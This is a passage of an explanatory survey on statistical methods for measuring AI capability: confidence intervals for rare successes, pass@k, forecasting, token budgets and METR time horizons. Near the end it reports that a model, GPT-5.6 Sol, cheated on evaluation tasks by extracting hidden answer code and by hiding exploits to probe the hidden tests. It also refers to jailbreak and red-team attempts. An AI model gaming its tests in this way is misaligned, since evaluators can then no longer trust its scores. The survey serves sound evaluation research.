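Sharpening the joint probability did not help in mathematics, and the paper's appendix gives an even lower figure for it, 0.648. Sharpening the marginal brought a large gain in mathematics, about the same as a majority vote, and did best of all on code, though its lead over power sampling on LiveCodeBench is tiny. The mathematics result suggests that a model's support for an answer, added up over its chains, can be well ahead of its accuracy on a single run. But the models in this test already solved many of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about models that never solve them.

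### Answers with many correct forms

The formula at the start of this section gives the likelihood of one string, but most questions have several correct strings. For example, a checker would accept 8/5, 1.6 or the same fraction in typesetting code. An evaluator therefore wants the sum of the marginal likelihoods of all the correct strings.

Scoring only one of several equivalent correct answers can produce false trends. If a model writes "8/5" with probability 0.60 and "1.6" with probability 0.35, its success rate is 95%, but the score for "8/5" is 0.60. If the next model writes "8/5" with probability 0.05 and "1.6" with probability 0.90, the score drops by a factor of twelve, although the success rate is still 95%.

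Using a single reference answer may matter less in training. When VeriFree's developers gave a small model a set of equivalent answers for each mathematics problem, its results improved only slightly. But a training signal only has to point in the right direction most of the time, while an evaluator comparing two models also needs the level to be right.

If the list of correct strings is short, the evaluator can score all of them and add up the results. For longer lists, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* compares two shortcuts. One picks a correct string at random, scores it and multiplies by the length of the list. The other samples an answer from the model and checks it. For a list of N strings and a total probability p of a correct answer after the chain, the worst-case variances are:

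- scoring a random correct string: (N − 1) × p²
- sampling an answer and checking it: p × (1 − p)

Sampling has the lower worst-case variance when p is above 1/N. The paper favours sampling because it treats this as the usual situation, since many questions have many correct forms. But p can be below 1/N when a model usually fails, and scoring then has the lower worst-case variance. With ten correct forms and a p of 1%, the worst-case variance is 0.0009 for scoring and 0.0099 for sampling, which is eleven times as large. With a thousand correct forms and the same p, sampling has the lower worst-case variance.

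Nobody can list every correct way to write a program. To check their method, Arzhantsev and colleagues compared 62 pairs of programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same problems under two settings. The programs were identical in 41 pairs, differed only in details such as variable names in 15, and did the same thing with different code in 6. Exact matching would have counted about a third of the pairs as disagreements. Sampling programs and running tests on them avoids this problem, which is a good reason to count successes on coding tasks even when every token probability is available.

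### Length limits

Evaluators always cap how much a model may write, and a chain that hits the cap produces no answer. The marginal therefore depends on both the model and the limit. In tests by Arzhantsev and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with ordinary sampling solved 28.5% of MATH-500 at a limit of 2,048 tokens, 62.3% at 4,096 and 84.5% at 8,192. Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 8.1% at the lowest limit to 26.6% at the highest.

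The measured success rate also depends on how the evaluator treats unfinished chains. If 40 chains out of 100 finish and 30 of those are right, the success rate is 30% when unfinished chains count as failures and 75% when they are left out. Leaving them out favours models that finish only on easy problems. Counting them as failures gives the actual success rate at that limit. How success changes with the limit is also a useful signal, covered later. New and old models should be compared at the same limit.

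### Forcing an answer partway

An evaluator can cut a reasoning chain short and make the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points in the chain gives a curve, which seems like the graded signal evaluators want.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how confidence changes during reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain after every sentence, closed the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and read the probability of the most likely next token. Confidence mostly changed in abrupt steps. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it was usually close to either its level without reasoning or its final level. In the typical chain, the largest jump from a single sentence was 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues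 kept only chains in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, which guaranteed a rise but did not require it to happen in a single sentence.

They call this jump the commitment boundary, and the text after it had little influence on the answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers in that later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they gave the model only the text up to the boundary and altered that, it kept its answer in 61% of runs.

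A forced answer measures what the model would say if stopped, which is a different quantity from the marginal. Before the boundary, models often gave a confident guess that they later dropped. In the gpt-oss-20b chains, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69. The curve also depends on how early a model tends to settle on an answer. Across datasets, gemma-4-26B often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Two models with the same success rate could therefore have very different forced-answer results at the halfway point. Scalena and colleagues recorded the top token whether or not it was correct, so an evaluator would have to score the correct answer instead to measure ability.

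*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to reach a given answer by sampling 50 continuations from each point in a chain of reasoning and counting how many reach that answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model found a sign error raised its chance of reaching its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%, while a similar-looking check earlier in the chain did not change that chance.

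Averaged over the model's own reasoning chains, the chance of reaching the correct answer from a partial chain is the same at every step. It equals the marginal probability of a correct answer, because continuing from a partial chain completes the same sampling process. This equality no longer holds if the model is stopped early.

Measuring the likelihood of success from the very start of the response also showed where better models gain. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses that were more likely than not to succeed at every point, from the first step on, from 24% to 61%. Moving from the 1.7B to the 8B model without thinking mode raised it from 25% to 39%. Du and colleagues found that these gains came almost entirely from a drop in responses that were never likely to succeed, while the rate at which models recovered midway changed little. Repeated runs from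 the question alone therefore capture most of the improvement.

Continuations also take a lot of computing power. At 50 per step, a chain of 300 steps needs 15,000 continuations, compared with about 300 short forced answers. To save computing power, Du and colleagues left out responses of more than 600 steps, which removed about a fifth of the thinking-mode responses.

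## Success frequency over repeated runs

Measuring the share of repeated runs that succeed requires only a model's final outputs, so it works through any API. It also works for agents, because a program can check whether an agent recovered the hidden string in a security exercise without using the probabilities of the agent's actions. The share is graded, but it usually stays at zero until the true success rate is high enough to produce a success within the number of runs the evaluator can do.

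### The estimate and its margin of error

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of successes c in n runs follows a binomial distribution. The estimate of p and its standard error are:

estimate = c / n

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they substitute c/n for it in the second formula. Three successes in ten runs give an estimate of 30% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

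A common 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable when successes are few. With one success in ten runs, the interval is −9% to 29%. With no successes in ten, it has zero width, as if the model were known to never succeed.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from that value of p. Solving for p gives the two ends:

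(c/n + z²/2n ± z × √((c/n)(1 − c/n)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the value of p at which c or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which c or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this usually makes it wider.

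| Successes | Estimate | Wilson 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% | 21% to 40% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

Ten runs are therefore too few to show that a model with three successes is better than one with a single success.

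### What zero successes rule out

When every run fails, the evaluator only needs an upper limit, and can put the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. The limit is the largest p that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds in 0 of 10 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The limit is 3.0% after 0 of 100 and 0.3% after 0 of 1,000. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

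Medical statisticians faced this problem before AI evaluators did. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that observing no adverse events does not show that the risk is zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, doesn't help when every result is zero, because every resample is also all zeros, as the quantum computing paper *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026) points out.

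Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of failures should change an evaluator's mind. She discusses tests that try to make a model produce harmful output, but the arithmetic applies equally to a dangerous task. Suppose the true success rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. An evaluator who makes 520 attempts, the number of harmful prompts in the widely used AdvBench set, will see no successes 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the lower rate. If the rate is instead either 1% or 0.5%, seeing none is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it.

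A model whose success rate doubled from 0.05% to 0.1% between versions would often score 0 out of 520 both times. A single genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but any number of failures leaves open the possibility that a better prompt would have worked.

### The cost of rare successes

If each run succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. This average, T, satisfies T = 1 + (1 − p) × T, because the evaluator always makes one run, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts again. Solving for T gives 1/p. For small p, a budget of 1/p runs has a 37% chance of producing no success, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p runs.

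Comparing two models takes many more runs than finding one success. The last column below gives the number of runs needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True rate | Average runs to first success | Runs for a 95% chance of a success | Runs per model to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | about 200 |
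| 1% | 100 | 299 | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | about 23,500 |

Running agents this many times takes a lot of compute. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, which used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run on average. At that average, 2,995 runs of a single task would use about 1.3 billion tokens. Milestone methods are designed to need fewer runs by estimating the success rate from partial progress.

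### What the measured rate depends on

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. They varied the scaffold and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run is the same.

In practice the runs still differed because of effects such as rounding on the servers. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reliably narrow it. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They went on to run different commands, and only one solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about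 nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement in the average over all 500 tasks.

Temperature and scaffold changed the success rate much more than chance did. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Devstral-2 showed no significant effect of temperature, but it solved 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite earlier findings that prompt changes that don't affect meaning, such as different spacing or punctuation, can shift performance substantially.

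Evaluators therefore need to keep these settings fixed when they compare models. An attacker can pick whichever settings work best, so a risk assessment should try several. The best of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck, so an evaluator who selects settings this way should measure the success rate again on fresh runs.

The formulas above also assume that runs are independent. Runs can fail together if an agent leaves files behind that affect the next run, or if a server fault hits a whole batch. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs in ten batches of ten, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective number of runs of 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 36. Zero successes would then be consistent with success rates up to roughly 8%, instead of 3%.

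Tasks add a second source of error when an evaluator averages over a benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two for M tasks with N runs each:

variance of the average = (variance of true rates between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

With 20 tasks, ten runs per task, an average success rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, the standard error is 7.0 points. Treating all 200 runs as independent draws at one common rate would give 2.8 points. Even unlimited runs on the same 20 tasks would only reduce the standard error from 7.0 to 6.7 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

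This matters if the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about a general ability such as hacking. If the question is only whether a new model does better on those 20 tasks, more runs can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. Milletarì and Kundu add that more runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### Success within k attempts

Someone who can retry cares about the chance that at least one attempt works. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

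success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, pass@k is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred.

The formula applies to one task with its own p. Using the average rate of a benchmark in its place gives wrong answers, as three imaginary benchmarks with the same average show:

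| Success rates of the tasks | Average rate | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Half the tasks 20%, half 0% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth of the tasks 100%, the rest 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Using the average success rate to predict success over several attempts can only overestimate it, because extra attempts help most on tasks that the model rarely solves and not at all on tasks it always solves. The prediction is therefore the highest figure that any mixture of tasks with that average could produce.

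An evaluator with n runs per task can avoid the average altogether, as long as k is no larger than n. For a task with c successes, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in ten runs and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. Averaging these estimates over tasks gives pass@k for the benchmark. If k is larger than n, there are no groups of k runs to count, so the evaluator has to extrapolate.

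### Power laws in repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how the share of tasks a model solves at least once grows with the number of attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. These models are now old, but the results show how much ability a single attempt can miss.

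More attempts didn't always reveal differences between models. Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, so they all scored zero.

For many models and benchmarks, the share solved roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts k:

−log(share solved) ≈ a × k^(−b)

A curve through the two DeepSeek results has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21 and predicts 65% after 1,000 attempts. This type of curve did not always fit well, and Brown and colleagues cite a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs as an example of a poor fit.

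Brown and colleagues also found that the curves of models from one family had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of k, but were shifted sideways. A weaker model with many attempts behaved much like a stronger one with fewer. An evaluator could therefore measure progress by recording how many attempts a model needs to solve, say, 5% of a benchmark. If one generation needs 1,000 attempts and the next needs 100, the model has improved, even if both generations score near zero on a single attempt. Brown and colleagues overlaid only Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models, so it is unclear whether the shapes also match across families of current reasoning models.

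The power law is odd because the failure rate on any one task falls exponentially, as (1 − p)ᵏ. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on individual mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, and they traced it to tasks with very low success rates.

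After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks with success rates well above 1/k, while most tasks with rates well below 1/k remain unsolved. The unsolved share depends on how many tasks have rates that close to zero. If the share of tasks with a rate below x shrinks like xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks like k^(−b). If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. By contrast, a single task with a 50% success rate remains unsolved after ten attempts only 0.1% of the time.

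The same account explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, with repeated jailbreak attempts succeeding faster than any power law predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt worked on this model within the sampling budget, so no very hard prompts slowed the average down.

### Forecasting beyond the runs

Companies would like to predict the results of thousands of attempts from a few dozen. The simplest method measures pass@k for small k, fits a straight line on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested such forecasts against data with 10,000 real attempts per task, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The straight-line method did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the estimates for different k come from the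 same runs, while the fitting method assumes independent points.

Kazdan and colleagues did better by modelling how success rates vary across tasks. They assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fitted it to the number of successes on each task. They also made each new attempt on one of the tasks with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest tasks determine the results at large k. Their forecasts were the closest to the measured results across models and datasets. With 10,000 attempts per task, though, they couldn't check accuracy for success rates below about one in 10,000.

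A good fit still depends on the assumed curve. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n runs per task determine the benchmark's pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks there are. Beyond that, different spreads of success rates can produce exactly the same pattern of counts and still imply different results. They calculated how wide the gap could be, using Brown and colleagues' data:

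| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 runs per task | Range consistent with 64 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

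These ranges assume an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind, so they leave out ordinary sampling error. With about 130 tasks, the ranges would be wider. The improvement from 16 to 64 runs is encouraging, but it depends on the benchmark, and Singh and Singh chose these four cases deliberately, so they may not be typical.

The beta curve also failed badly on the school mathematics problems. It predicted that about 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was around 0.2%. One problem out of 127 had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while all the others were above 20%. A smooth curve fitted to a benchmark like that assigns almost no probability to a single very hard task.

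Forecasts are weakest for tasks a model has not yet solved, which are the ones early warning is about. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3%, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. A narrower forecast requires assumptions about how the task resembles others that the model does solve.

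*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across different requests instead of repeated attempts at one. The researchers found that the highest probabilities of a request producing a given harmful behaviour grow predictably with the number of requests. Their forecasts held for up to three orders of magnitude more requests than they had tested. The method suits a developer who wants to predict what millions of users will encounter, but it requires an estimate of each request's probability, which is hard to get by counting occurrences when the behaviour is rare.

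### Solving a task once or every time

The chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, which researchers write as pass^k. It measures reliability, and it can be far lower than pass@k for the same model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average single-run score but second on estimated pass^20.

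The gap also appears with far fewer runs. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats at least one success in three runs as a sign of capability and three out of three as a sign of reliability. Reliability scores were one-half to one-third of capability scores.

A company that wants an agent to process refunds needs it to succeed on every attempt. For a dangerous capability, one success may be enough for harm, so pass@k is the better measure. It is also far more sensitive for weak models. At a success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%, while the chance of 20 successes is about 10⁻²⁶. The evaluator should base k on how many attempts an attacker could make, which may be many more than the evaluator can run. If money is the limit, the evaluator should measure success against the token budget.

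Attackers may also do better than 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, because they can learn from each failure. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts don't account for this, because they assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of success.

A success only helps an attacker who can recognise it. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Picking the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when a login works, so every extra attempt helps, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may have to test each version in a laboratory to find the right one.

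## Success as a function of budget and task length

A success rate describes a model at one token budget, on one task or one set of tasks. Measuring it at many budgets, or on tasks of many lengths, gives a curve instead of a single number. That curve can differ between two models even if both fail the hardest tasks every time.

### Success against token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how success grows with the token budget. In the main experiment, the researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks. They added existing data from two hacking benchmarks (a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges and a simulated 32-step network attack), which brought the total to 12 models.

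In the main experiment, each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct. A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times.

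The cumulative curve comes from the token count at which each run first produced a correct answer:

S(t) = number of runs with a correct answer within t tokens / number of runs

Suppose that three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate is then 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million, so five long runs also give a success rate for every smaller budget. Inferring results for smaller budgets from long runs is valid only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left, according to a July 2026 note on capability metrics by METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. A model told it has 1 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 10 million.

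McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate at the largest budget normally used for each benchmark with the rate at their own budget limit. The last column below shows the average gain in success rate per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
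| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. Its raw gain was small, but its budget rose by little more than a third. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems. Each problem is worth about 8 points, so the average gain amounts to one or two problems per model. The gain also had a reported spread of 11 points either way.

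McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a model's score had levelled off by comparing its score at the token limit with its score at half the limit. They counted a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. A model that scored 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million would have a slope of about 10 and count as still rising. Scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges, even at 50 million tokens. The measured success rate on the capture-the-flag challenges is therefore only a lower bound on what the same set-up would achieve with a larger token budget.

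A plateau can also come from the rules of the test. To avoid waste, the researchers stopped a run when a second model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. On SWE-Bench Pro, this rule ended 92% of the runs without feedback, and only 0.3% of the runs with feedback used up their tokens. Raising the token limit from 16 to 30 million could not affect runs that had already stopped. The flat curve shows that the models ran out of new answers in this scaffold, and a scaffold that pushed them towards different approaches might give a steeper curve.

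### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model may have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, solves the old ones more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separate these three effects. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

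Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded the network attack because it is a single task. On the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

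Much of the gain in newer models appears only at large budgets, so an evaluator who tests every generation at the same small budget may underestimate the progress. If newer models had mostly gained efficiency, their curves would be shifted copies of the old ones, and a small budget would show the progress as well as a large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

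Reach and reliability are less distinct than their names suggest, because both depend on the same success rates. If the success rate on a task rises from 10% for an older model to 30% for a newer one, the chance of at least two successes in five runs rises from 8% to 47%. The task will then often count as newly within reach, although the older model could already solve it occasionally. Reach is also a late signal for early warning, since it doesn't count a task that the model has solved only once.

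### What feedback on correctness changes

In runs with feedback, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In runs without feedback, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved." Extra answers raised scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

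With feedback, the curve describes a model that searches with the help of a perfect checker. Without feedback, a run still earned credit if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Neither condition therefore measures the success rate of one unaided run. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer of the runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks, and it fell furthest on HealthBench. It stayed the same on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had found it. The condition with feedback is most realistic for tasks such as code exploits, where an attacker can check each attempt.

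The same total budget can also be used for one long run or split among several short ones. With ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam was 60.6%, compared with 41.7% for a single long run. On FrontierMath the difference was small (65.3% compared with 62.5%), and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the budget split. Splitting the budget became the better choice at roughly 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where an attempt needs more depth to succeed. An evaluator who tries only one arrangement may therefore underestimate what a model can do with a given budget.

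Evaluators can also use the curve to find the cost of a given success rate, which METR's note describes as expenditure at a fixed score. The related cost-of-pass metric divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, so a $5 run that works 2% of the time costs $250 per success. Both measures can track a capability as it becomes cheaper, but neither has a finite value until the model can do the task at all.

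### Success against human time

The other common scale is the time a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR starts by timing skilled professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If no usable time exists, an expert estimates it. A model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

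P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The fitting program picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any probability p:

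horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With h = 289 minutes, the second figure requires 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.585. The formula then gives a success rate for any task length:

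| Human time for the task | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve falls slowly, which is why the two horizons are so far apart. The slow decline also makes the time horizon useful as a continuous measure of capability, because a model's results on shorter tasks can be used to predict its success rate on long tasks it has never solved. For a 40-hour task, the formula gives a success rate of 22%. This prediction depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, since even METR's later and larger task set contains no task longer than 30 hours.

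METR (2026) measured Opus 4.5 again after enlarging the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and moving to different evaluation software. The model's 50% horizon became 320 minutes, and its 95% interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. Other models' horizons changed much more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty that had made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

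### What the horizon depends on

In its March analysis of the method, METR (2026) showed how much the result for long tasks depends on very short ones. The logistic curve gives a strong model a nearly 100% chance of passing a trivial task, so an occasional failure there makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

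The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates on average, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the assumed curve largely builds in the steady trend, because a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to land on the trend line.

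A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. An evaluator worried about one particular dangerous task can't tell from the curve which third it belongs to.

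Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits reports that, compared with software tasks, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A horizon from software tasks therefore gives little guidance about laboratory biology, for example. Even within software and research, clean benchmark tasks overstate what models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark extrapolations with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In those records, models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But company staff choose which tasks to hand over, so these records are not a neutral sample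 either.

A larger token budget raises success on long tasks, so a model's measured time horizon depends on the budget. METR aims for token limits high enough that success has levelled off. Its July note quotes the AI Security Institute as capping one analysis at 2.5 million tokens, which kept success rates low enough to define a time horizon. Horizons calculated under such different limits are not comparable.

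### When the tasks run out

A logistic curve can't reliably locate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half unless the model fails enough tasks. If it passes nearly every task, the estimated horizon can grow almost without limit. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people completed only five of them under timed conditions. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

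With so few long tasks, a handful of disputed runs can decide the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

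| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

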